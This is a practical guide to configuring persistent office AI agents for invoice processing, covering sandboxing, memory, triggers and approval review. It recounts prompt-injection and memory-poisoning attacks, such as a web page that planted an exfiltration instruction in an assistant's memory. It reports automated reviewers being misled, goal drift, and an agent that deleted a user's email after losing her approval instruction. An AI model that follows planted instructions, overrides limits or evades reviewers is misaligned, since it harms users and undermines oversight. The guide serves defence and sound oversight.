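Microsoft's servers have applied both sets of rights correctly. The administrator limited the connector's token to a narrow scope but did not restrict the clerk's account, so the cookie for her normal browser session still carries all her rights.

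In ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT, not the user, chooses between the connector and the cloud browser during the task. If one route returns an error, an agent that keeps trying may use the other, without any bad intent. Single sign-on can make the problem worse, because an agent with a signed-in Google or Microsoft session may be able to open several of the firm's other applications without a new password.

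An agent could easily end up doing invoice work in the browser. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among the cloud browser's uses, although it advises using a connector where one supports the task. ChatGPT is designed to ask for confirmation before making payments or taking other actions that are hard to reverse. That helps only if it recognises that an action is hard to reverse, and changing a supplier's bank details may look like routine editing.

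The most dependable way to prevent an agent from taking an action in an application is to remove that permission from the agent's account, so that the application rejects the action however it is requested. Where that isn't possible, the administrator should block the application's website in the agent's browser and make sure the agent isn't signed in to the application.

### The settings, in order

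An administrator should start by restricting which network addresses the computer can reach, because this limits every program on it. OpenAI's developer containers, for example, send all outgoing traffic through a proxy that checks it against an allowlist of permitted addresses. The list should contain only what the job needs. If it includes a popular file-sharing service, the agent may be able to upload a file to anybody's account there, including an attacker's. The administrator also needs to find out whether the list covers the browser and the connectors, since some products run these on other machines. If the connectors run on the vendor's servers, the firm may be able to turn off the computer's own internet access completely.

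If the job needs a browser, the next decision is which sites the agent may open. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks about each new site by default. It can instead approve sites automatically unless the address looks unsafe, or allow everything, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. Asking every time suits a task that someone is watching, but an overnight task will wait until morning for an answer. A short list of allowed sites, with "always ask" for the rest, works better.

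Computer use, the ability to see a screen and operate programs with a mouse and keyboard, should stay off unless the job depends on a program that has no connector. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, a dot can't control its browser or computer while it looks for useful work unprompted. That restriction doesn't cover work the user has assigned, so an administrator still has to decide whether to allow computer use for standing tasks.

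Downloads and uploads carry different risks. A harmful download may do little damage on an isolated machine, but the agent could later copy it to a shared drive. A single upload can disclose a price list. If the product has separate settings for the two, the firm can let an agent download documents from a website without letting it upload any there.

Linking the agent to an employee's laptop removes the main protection of a cloud computer. Copying the two or three files the agent needs onto its own machine takes a minute and exposes much less. An employee who needs a link, perhaps for a program that runs only on her laptop, should remove it when the task is finished.

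The last setting is the reset, which can easily leave some of the agent's access or data in place. Clearing a site's data in ChatGPT's cloud browser signs the agent out of that site but doesn't revoke a connector's token, and deleting the agent's files doesn't undo entries it made in other applications. Some products also store the agent's memory separately from its computer, so resetting the computer may not clear it. If the firm suspects a stolen session, an administrator should use the website's own option to sign out all devices, because a stolen copy of a cookie may still work after the agent's copy is deleted. The administrator should save the logs before resetting anything.

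#### What an Enterprise administrator can switch for dots

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists five things that administrators can manage for dots: access to the feature, personal dots, computer capabilities, connected apps and messaging. It doesn't divide computer capabilities into network destinations, browser use or downloads. An administrator who needs to allow browsing but forbid downloads would need to check whether the workspace's settings have a separate switch for each.

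OpenAI's controls for Codex, its coding product, are more detailed. *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* lists site access, uploads, downloads and browsing history as separate capabilities. Computer use has its own control for saved approvals. Members can't use an approval to override an administrator's restriction. These policies may not apply to a dot.

Codex's ordinary website approvals can last for one response or for a whole conversation. Approval for a whole conversation makes sense in a coding session that ends the same day. But a persistent agent's conversation may never end, so buyers should look for approvals that expire on a set date.

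### Testing the isolation

In 2026, AI labs disclosed that agents had reached external systems from test environments the labs had misconfigured. Since even specialists make this mistake, an administrator should test an office agent's isolation before relying on it.

The tests can use harmless material. The administrator can ask the agent to do each of the following and see what happens:

- open an ordinary website that isn't on its list
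- find a test file saved on the clerk's laptop
- send a message to a colleague through webmail, after the administrator has removed the right to send
- open a test file that another agent under the same login has saved.

When the administrator tests a limit, the agent may decline because its instructions forbid the action. This shows that the model followed its instructions this time, but not that a technical limit exists. The administrator should tell the agent that the test is authorised and ask it to try anyway. The limit works if the attempt then fails with an error from the network or the application. After a reset, the administrator should check that the test files and sign-ins are gone. The tests are worth repeating after a major product update, which may add a new way around the limits.

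### The computer for the invoice agent

The invoice agent needs little from its computer. It has to open attachments, extract text and do arithmetic, and both systems it works with have connectors.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | A cloud computer used only for this job | No other agent can open the invoices |
| Network destinations | Only those the two connectors need | The job requires no other sites |
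| Browser | Off | A signed-in session could have wider rights than the connectors |
| Saved passwords | None | The connectors use tokens |
| Computer use | Off | The job involves no desktop programs |
| Downloads and uploads | Attachments from the invoice mailbox; no uploads | Invoices arrive by email, and drafts go through the accounting connector |
| Link to a laptop | Off | The clerk's files aren't among the job's inputs |
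| Reset | Monthly, once the accounts team has finished that month's invoices | The computer then holds about 400 invoices at most |

With the browser off, the agent can't look up a supplier or fetch an invoice from a portal, so a clerk has to do both. That takes some time each month, but it also means the agent can't read pages on the open web or use webmail.

If the firm's product can't turn off the browser for this one agent, the administrator should block the webmail and accounting sites in the browser and never sign the agent in to either. The mail administrator can also add a server rule that rejects all mail sent from the agent's account. In the accounting system, the role assigned to the agent's account already blocks payments and changes to bank details, whether or not the agent uses the browser.

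## Setting what the agent remembers and when it starts work

The monthly reset will clear old invoices from the agent's computer, but it may not clear the agent's memory or standing tasks. The firm has to decide what the agent should remember, since that affects how it handles the next invoice, and what should trigger it to work without being asked.

### How an agent continues yesterday's work

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Each time the agent starts work, the product assembles a text for the model to read, usually made up of the standing instructions, some of the earlier conversation, any saved memories that look relevant and the new material, such as an invoice. The agent can use a correction from last week only if the product includes it in that text or the agent looks it up.

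The text has a maximum length, called the context window. When the history approaches this limit, many products replace the older part with a summary written by a model. Developers call this compaction. It lets a conversation continue for months, but anything the summary omits stops influencing the agent unless the product has stored it somewhere else.

| What the product keeps | What it is good for | How it can mislead the agent |
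|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Recent questions and answers in full | A new correction can get lost among many older examples |
| Summary of older history | Months of work in a few pages | It may drop a condition or present a guess as a fact |
| Saved memories | Preferences and corrections that apply to new conversations | They go out of date, and the product may not retrieve the right one |
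| Notes and files | Details that don't fit in the conversation | The agent may not open them, or may rely on its own earlier mistake |
| Task list | Work that is still outstanding | An item marked as done may not be done |

Suppose the head of accounts payable tells the agent to accept delivery charges of up to $20 from one supplier until its new price list arrives. A summary could shorten this to "accept delivery charges from this supplier". The agent would then have a rule with no upper limit or end date, and would be unable to tell from its history that anything was missing.

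Saved memories have similar problems. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, stored only what users asked it to remember. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the current version writes a profile from users' conversations and updates it in the background. The article gives success rates of 82.8% for recalling facts, 71.3% for taking preferences into account and 75.1% for keeping memories current. An accounts agent whose memories were out of date a quarter of the time would apply many expired payment terms, although these results are for ChatGPT's ordinary memory and may not apply to dots.

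Users also don't choose most of what ChatGPT saves. Tech Times' *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries, most of which the AI had initiated. Users can review and correct their profile on a ChatGPT page, but Caswell (2026) points out in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

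### The instruction that a summary dropped

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and reading it filled the context window. The agent compacted its history and, by her account, lost the instruction to wait. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she reached the Mac mini it was running on.

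Both the story and the explanation come from Yue, but the explanation fits the way compaction works and shows why a small trial can be misleading. Her test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not reveal what compaction would do to her instruction. An owner who tries an agent on 20 invoices could miss the problem for the same reason.

The requirement for approval existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The summary could not have removed the limit if the agent product had held every deletion until Yue approved it, or if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete. Many products keep standing instructions in a separate field and send them in full on every run. These instructions should survive compaction, although the model can still fail to follow them. A buyer should ask which text the product never summarises.

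### Drifting from the assigned goal

An agent can also depart from its job while the instruction is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposing them to pressure towards competing goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel. However, every model tested drifted to some degree. The drift was accompanied by a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the agent's history as that history became longer.

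An accounts agent might remember 200 invoices with trivial rounding differences, all of which the team accepted. It may then treat the next difference as trivial too, even if it is $900 and the agent's written job description still requires it to ask.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same trading simulation and found that newer models did better, mostly keeping to their goal even under deliberate pressure. But many of them drifted when given a history in which a weaker model had already done so. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Vendors sometimes add new models behind an existing agent, as OpenAI has done with dots since September, and a new model may continue from an older one's history and repeat its drift. Starting a new conversation from the written job is safer after a change of model.

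More memory would not solve every problem on long runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the agents rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. An accounts agent that wrongly believes a credit note has arrived could fail in the same way with plenty of room left in its context window.

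An owner who changes a rule has good reason to edit the job definition and restart the agent from it, instead of sending another correction in the chat. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, with the instructions given either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, and repeating the earlier pieces recovered only part of the loss.

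### False or hostile memories

An instruction injected into an invoice normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it, but if the agent saves the instruction to memory, it can affect every later session.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with a four-step attack on a travel assistant it had built on Amazon's Bedrock service.

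1. A user asked the assistant to read a web page that the attacker controlled.
2. The page contained text written to look like part of the instructions for summarising the session.
3. The summary therefore included the attacker's instruction, and the product saved it to memory.
4. In a later session, the product loaded that memory, and the assistant sent the user's booking details to the attacker inside a web address.

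The user saw nothing unusual in the later session. Unit 42 attacked its own demonstration agent, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a commercial product.

If several people share an agent, an attacker may not even need a malicious document. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues attacked agents that store past requests and reuse them as examples. The attacker, an ordinary user who could only ask questions, worded them so that the agent stored misleading reasoning, such as swapping one patient's record for another's. When a different user later asked about the first patient, the agent could retrieve the stored example and follow it. More than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records caused the intended error about 70% of the time.

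Those rates came from conditions that favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory-Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on agents that handle medical records and found it much less effective when the memory already held plenty of legitimate entries. A newly installed agent with an almost empty memory is therefore probably the easiest to mislead. The paper also tested filters that score each memory's trustworthiness, but a strict filter could reject everything and a loose one let subtle attacks through.

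Companies have already tried a mild version of this attack for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that "Summarize with AI" buttons on some web pages contained hidden prompts with instructions for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, they found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies. They counted attempts, so the number of assistants that followed the instructions is unknown.

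The invoice agent can't change bank details, but a false memory could still help a fraudster. If the agent saved a note that a supplier's new account "has been confirmed by phone", it might stop flagging invoices whose bank details differ from those on file. It should therefore never rely on memory for a fact that the accounting system holds, and should look up bank details, prices and payment terms there each time.

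### What can start the work

A persistent agent can start work when a person asks, at a scheduled time, when something happens in a connected application, or on its own initiative. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes a variant in which ChatGPT watches for changes over time.

Work that starts with a request is the easiest to supervise because somebody is usually waiting for the answer. A schedule starts the work whether or not it still makes sense. If the firm decided on Wednesday to withhold payment from a supplier, the agent would still include that supplier in Thursday's scheduled payment batch unless somebody had recorded the decision in the accounting system.

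Event triggers usually rely on a webhook, a message that one application sends another as soon as something changes. Since 25 August, tasks in ChatGPT Work have been able to start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. OpenAI says actions requiring approval pause until the user reviews them.

An event trigger lets outsiders determine how often the agent runs. A supplier's faulty billing system could send the same invoice 300 times and use up the month's spending limit in a night. An agent can also trigger itself, for example by posting in the Slack channel it monitors. Webhooks sometimes fail to arrive or arrive twice. Comparing the mailbox with the ledger on a schedule will find invoices the agent missed, and the search for an existing draft, described in the section on the agent's job, prevents duplicates.

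Shared tasks can multiply without anyone noticing. Users on OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can share a scheduled task, and each recipient can set up an independent copy with their own connected apps. Ending the original probably won't end the copies.

### Work the agent starts on its own initiative

OpenAI calls a dot's unprompted work proactive research. At regular intervals, the dot reviews its information about the user, their past conversations and the sources it can access. It then looks for ways to be more useful and makes a suggestion. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, described the process in an interview covered by Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026). He said that a dot used by an engineer at a drone start-up found and analysed a service outage before the engineer noticed it. An early version was less helpful to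 Embiricos, warning him of a meeting three minutes before it began.

According to OpenAI's help page, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, a dot can read permitted connected sources and save private notes during this research. The research tools can't directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. Users can write custom rules for what their dot may do on its own, but these rules can't loosen the research limits.

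This removes some serious risks. A dot that misunderstands an email overnight can't reply to it with its research tools, and it can't use a browser to get around a connector's limits. These restrictions are built into the tools, so they should hold even if the model has read a hostile instruction.

The notes are the main remaining risk. A human resources manager's dot might read a salary review overnight, save the figures and include one in a report she later asks it to post. A false statement in an email can also get into a note and influence assigned work, during which the dot has tools that can act. The help page's word "directly" matters because the ordinary action rules apply to anything the dot does with its findings afterwards.

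The connection may also give the agent more access than its research requires. According to Infobae, TechCrunch tried dots and found that the product would not accept read-only access to cloud storage. A user who wants her dot to read her files may therefore have to approve a connection that also lets it change them during assigned work. Embiricos acknowledged that OpenAI needs to build much more detailed controls.

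Unprompted work also uses computing capacity and adds to the conversation history. Dots put proactive updates and the results of scheduled runs in the same conversation, so a busy dot will probably reach compaction sooner. A user who rarely finds the suggestions useful has good reason to limit them.

### What remains after disconnecting or deleting

Disconnecting an application stops new access through that connection. But when Search Engine Journal checked OpenAI's help pages on 30 September 2026, disconnecting didn't erase what a dot had already saved from the application. Users couldn't view or edit individual memories, and they could clear them only by resetting the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

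Little had changed by December. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users can ask a dot not to use certain information but still can't delete individual memories. To clear what a dot has retained, they have to delete the dot. Users can now stop tasks from a dot's activity view, but that view doesn't replace a list of memories.

| What the user does | What it removes or stops | What remains |
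|---|---|---|
| Disconnects an app from a dot | New access through that connection | Anything the dot has saved from the app |
| Asks the dot not to use a fact | Use of the fact, if the dot complies | The stored fact |
| Deletes an ordinary ChatGPT chat | The chat | Any memory ChatGPT saved from it |
| Deletes the dot | The context the dot has retained | Chats, files and memories that ChatGPT saved separately |

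The third row comes from India TV's *ChatGPT Privacy Center rolling out soon*. Correcting a fact on the memory page in ChatGPT's settings may not correct it in the user's dot.

A dot's memory can only be cleared as a whole, so sensitive material is better kept out from the start. An employee with one question about a confidential document shouldn't connect the folder that holds it to her dot. If the firm's rules allow her to use ChatGPT for the document, a temporary chat is safer because it doesn't create or change memory. Keeping the dot's instructions and task list in a separate document also helps, because if she has to delete the dot, she can set up a new one in about an hour instead of trying to recall six months of corrections.

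### Memory and triggers for the invoice agent

The invoice agent needs very little memory. Orders, prices and earlier invoices are all in the accounting system, so the agent can treat each invoice as a separate task.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A new one for each invoice and each batch, starting with the full job definition | The history stays short, and a misleading invoice can't affect the next one |
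| Saved memory | Off; if the product doesn't allow that, cleared at the monthly reset | The agent should look facts up |
| Exceptions for particular suppliers | A list in the task's instructions, each with an expiry date and the owner's approval | The team can read the list and correct it |
| Event trigger | New mail in the invoice mailbox, up to 60 runs a day | The firm receives about 20 invoices per working day, so more than 60 suggests a fault |
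| Scheduled trigger | Thursday morning, starting with a search for invoices that have no draft or question | The search finds missed events before the agent prepares the batch |
| Own initiative | Off | The job definition covers all the work the firm wants |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, for both triggers | The owner has to renew the job deliberately |

An agent that starts each invoice from the job definition rereads it about 400 times a month, with no effort from the owner. If the firm's product keeps everything in one long conversation, she should paste in the current definition every Thursday before the batch, and again whenever the vendor changes the model. Either way, the agent can't release payments or change bank details, because its account lacks both rights.

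Some products have no setting for an end date on standing tasks. In that case, the administrator can set the agent's account to expire on 31 March, if the firm's directory supports this. A calendar reminder is less reliable, since the agent keeps running if the owner ignores it.

The agent should also keep a task record in the team task's results, where the accounts payable team can read it. Each invoice gets one line with its number, arrival time, matching order, outcome, and any open question and who answered it. If the firm clears the agent's memory or changes products, a clerk or another agent can continue from that record. The clerk should still compare the record with the mailbox occasionally, because the agent can make mistakes in it.

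Before the agent starts on live invoices, the head of accounts payable can test whether it keeps following its instructions over a long run of work. She adds a harmless rule, such as raising a question about every invoice from an invented supplier. She then runs a full month of old invoices in a test copy of the accounting system, followed by one from that supplier. She can also test for false memories by sending an invoice that asks the agent to remember new bank details, then a second invoice with the same details a week later. The agent should raise a question about both invoices.

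## Deciding what needs approval and who reviews it

The invoice agent now starts work by itself about 20 times a working day, often with nobody watching. Its account can't release payments or edit supplier records, but the agent can draft an entry for the wrong amount or put a disputed invoice in the weekly payment batch. The firm therefore has to decide which of the agent's actions somebody should check.

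A review point is a defined moment when a person or a separate system checks the agent's work, before or after it takes effect. Having too few review points lets mistakes through, but so does having too many, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests stop reading them.

### Sorting the agent's actions

The owner can place the review points in four steps.

1. List what the agent can do, working from its connector rights and computer settings. "Handle invoices" is too broad to sort, but "create a draft entry" is about the right size.
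2. For each action, ask whether someone could undo it, whether it affects anyone outside the firm, how much money it could move and how sensitive the information is.
3. Choose one of the five treatments in the table below, based on the most worrying of the four answers. Posting a salary list in a team channel costs nothing and reaches no outsiders, but the sensitivity of the list is enough reason to require a person's approval.
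4. Estimate how many reviews this creates each month and how long they take. If the reviewers don't have that much time, take a right away from the agent or change the process.

| Treatment | When it fits | Example from accounts work |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The action is easy to undo and discloses nothing | Comparing an invoice with its order |
| Sampling afterwards | Each mistake is cheap to correct, but the agent may repeat it | Recording which invoices it has handled |
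| Automated reviewer | There are too many actions for a person to read, and the firm could tolerate an occasional miss | Running commands on its own computer |
| Approval by a person | The action is hard to undo or affects outsiders, and is rare enough for someone to read each request | Emailing a supplier about a disputed price |
| Reserved to a person | A single mistake could be serious | Releasing a payment |

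Whether an action is reversible depends partly on when somebody notices it. A clerk can delete a wrong ledger entry before Thursday's payments, but afterwards she has to ask the supplier for the money back. If a firm pays suppliers weekly but checks a sample of entries only once a month, it will find most of its mistakes after the money has gone out.

Sampling finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If 5% of the lines in the agent's task record are wrong, a clerk who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% are wrong, her chance falls to 18%. Errors often come from one supplier's layout, so she should spread the sample across suppliers.

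Reserving an action for a person gives more protection than requiring approval for it. When an action needs approval, the agent's account has permission to do it and the agent product waits for a person to agree, so a careless click or a fault in the product can let the action through. When an action is reserved, the agent's account lacks that permission, and a person carries out the action in the application.

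### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the review would prevent, outweighs the time and effort it takes. The harm prevented is usually less than the harm the error could cause, because reviewers miss some errors.

Suppose one in 200 invoices with bank details that differ from those on file is fraudulent, the average payment is $8,000, and phoning the supplier catches 90% of the frauds. Each call then prevents an expected loss of $36 (0.005 × 0.9 × $8,000). Five minutes of a clerk's time at $45 an hour costs $3.75, so the call is clearly worthwhile.

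The owner probably doesn't know how many of these invoices are fraudulent, but she can calculate how common fraud must be for the call to be worth its cost. With the same figures, the threshold is about one invoice in 1,900. She can judge whether fraud is more common than that without a precise estimate.

Approving each attachment the agent opens is much less worthwhile. Each approval takes 20 seconds and costs 25 cents. If the agent opens the wrong attachment 1% of the time and each mistake wastes a dollar of computing, an approval prevents at most one cent of harm on average.

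Another drawback of requiring approval is delay. A request that arrives at two in the morning may wait seven hours for an answer, which is fine for a payment due on Thursday but not for a hotel room that is about to sell out. An extra check is also less useful if it repeats an existing one. The accounting system already looks for duplicate invoice numbers, so a person who looks for them again prevents very few additional errors.

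The rule uses averages, so it is unsuitable for decisions that could cause a loss the firm couldn't absorb. If one wrong payment could leave the firm unable to pay its staff, a person should approve every payment, even when the expected loss is small.

### What an approval request has to show

To decide whether to approve the week's payments, the head of accounts payable needs to see exactly what will happen and what is unusual about it. A request that reads only "Approve this week's payments?" gives her almost none of that information.

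Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests requirements that also suit a business. Before a purchase, the agent should show the full cost, including taxes, shipping and recurring charges. Before sending a message, it should show the exact wording and the recipients. Before changing an account or a booking, it should explain the consequences and whether the user can reverse them. A business reviewer also needs to see the evidence behind the proposal and know what happens if she doesn't answer.

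A usable request for a payment batch might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Accept the draft batch for Thursday 14 January: 96 payments to 71 suppliers, $182,400 in total |
| Unusual items | Three suppliers the firm has never paid before; one payment more than twice the supplier's usual amount |
| Left out | Four invoices with open questions |
| Evidence | A link from each payment to its invoice and order |
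| Reversibility | Staff can edit the batch until they release it; the bank may be unable to recover money afterwards |
| If nobody answers | The batch remains a draft |

The total and the list of unusual items should come from the accounting system rather than the agent's summary. An agent that misread an invoice will repeat the error in its summary, and one that followed a hidden instruction may describe a harmful change as routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for its coding agent, Claude Code. An automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer can read the agent's explanation but should look at the facts first.

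An approval covers only the action, content, recipients and amount in the request. Suppose a clerk approves an agent's email asking a supplier to explain a price. The agent's next email might say that the firm will withhold payment, which she hasn't agreed to. Tom's Guide therefore recommends telling a dot that approval of one message doesn't permit future ones. For the same reason, if the head of accounts payable approves a payment batch and the agent then adds an invoice to it, her approval should lapse.

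Repeated permission requests can be tedious, and in December OpenAI made dots less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. A user who relies on dots to ask should find out which actions it treats as covered by an earlier permission. She can write a standing permission as a rule with limits, for example that the agent may send a specific reminder, with set wording, to five named suppliers until 31 March.

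### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session,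 but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a clerk handling her employer's money. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that did better in the study. The drop during sessions is harder to dismiss, because all the testers worked under the same conditions.

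Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they spot, but it does suggest that they read the plans. An accounts manager will probably pay more attention to one weekly batch than to 96 separate requests about the payments in it.

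People who tire of approval requests also tend to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that Anthropic considers them equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such commands can do almost anything.

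However, people don't necessarily become less watchful with experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents, based on millions of interactions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Part of the increase in automatic approval reflects the product's default setting, which required approval for each action until users changed it.

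Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. That can work for a programmer who is at her desk while the agent runs, but nobody is there to interrupt an invoice agent at two in the morning. An unattended agent needs review points where it waits for approval before taking the few actions that matter.

An owner can reduce reviewer fatigue by combining routine updates into one daily summary and interrupting only for decisions that can't wait, as Tom's Guide suggests. She can also check for fatigue by occasionally adding an obviously wrong invoice to a test batch and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

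### Using an AI model as the reviewer

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or refuses the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results for the reviewers in their coding products. The results don't cover office work, but they give an idea of what such a reviewer can do.

#### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in a specified folder and run local commands. It needs approval for actions outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website. Auto-review sends each approval request to a separate agent, which considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

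Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

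The separation matters because the main agent is assigned to finish the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should go ahead. When it refuses, it gives a reason, which helps the main agent look for an alternative. Repeated refusals stop the run, in case the main agent is rewording requests to get past the reviewer.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To estimate what Auto-review misses, OpenAI tested it on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three main categories: running malicious code, stealing secrets and uploading data to outsiders.

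When the injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the added cases because it didn't consider them serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. An accounts department might treat data tampering as more serious, since changing one digit in a bank account number can redirect a payment.

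Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their own attack tests, people and automated systems misled it into approving commands. It also can't check actions inside the sandbox, and a model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

#### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode automatically allows some safe actions, such as reading files and editing those in the current project. A reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision about the rest, with instructions to block an action if the case is unclear. If it blocks an action, it reviews it again with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both passes together blocked 0.4%.

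The second pass also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the first pass missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the 17% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer accepted this as permission for an action that overwrote part of the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. A person who approves the agent's requests without reading the details can make the same mistake.

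If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. When Claude Code runs without a screen, there is nobody to ask, so the process ends. An owner who uses this kind of reviewer for overnight work needs an alert when a run ends. Otherwise, she may not learn for days that some invoices are still unprocessed.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the 1,053 human testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Having a tired person check the same actions as well would therefore have improved the result very little. Even so, Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

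These reviewers are also becoming the default. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps on those plans. Team plan administrators who have relied on staff to approve each action should check which mode their staff are using.

### Why the miss rates may not apply to invoices

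These rates vary widely, even for the same product, so a figure from one test may not hold for an owner's own agent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

| Reviewer | Test | Share of harmful actions missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
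| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections, three main categories | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 128 ambiguous requests | 81% | Machine Heart |

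Much of this variation comes from how clear-cut the cases were. The dangerous command in the tester study was obvious, whereas the stress test deliberately used ambiguous requests. Most mistakes in accounts work are ambiguous too, because a wrong draft entry looks just like a correct one.

A reviewer may also lack the information it needs. Auto mode's reviewing model doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages the agent has read, which protects it from instructions hidden there. If the invoice agent misread $1,900 as $9,100, a reviewer built this way would receive a request to create a draft for $9,100 without the invoice to check it against. The accounting system holds the order, so it would find the error by comparing the draft with the order.

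Attack tests raise another problem because the agent and its reviewer both affect the result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with Auto-review. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, although the two tests used different attacks and measured different things.

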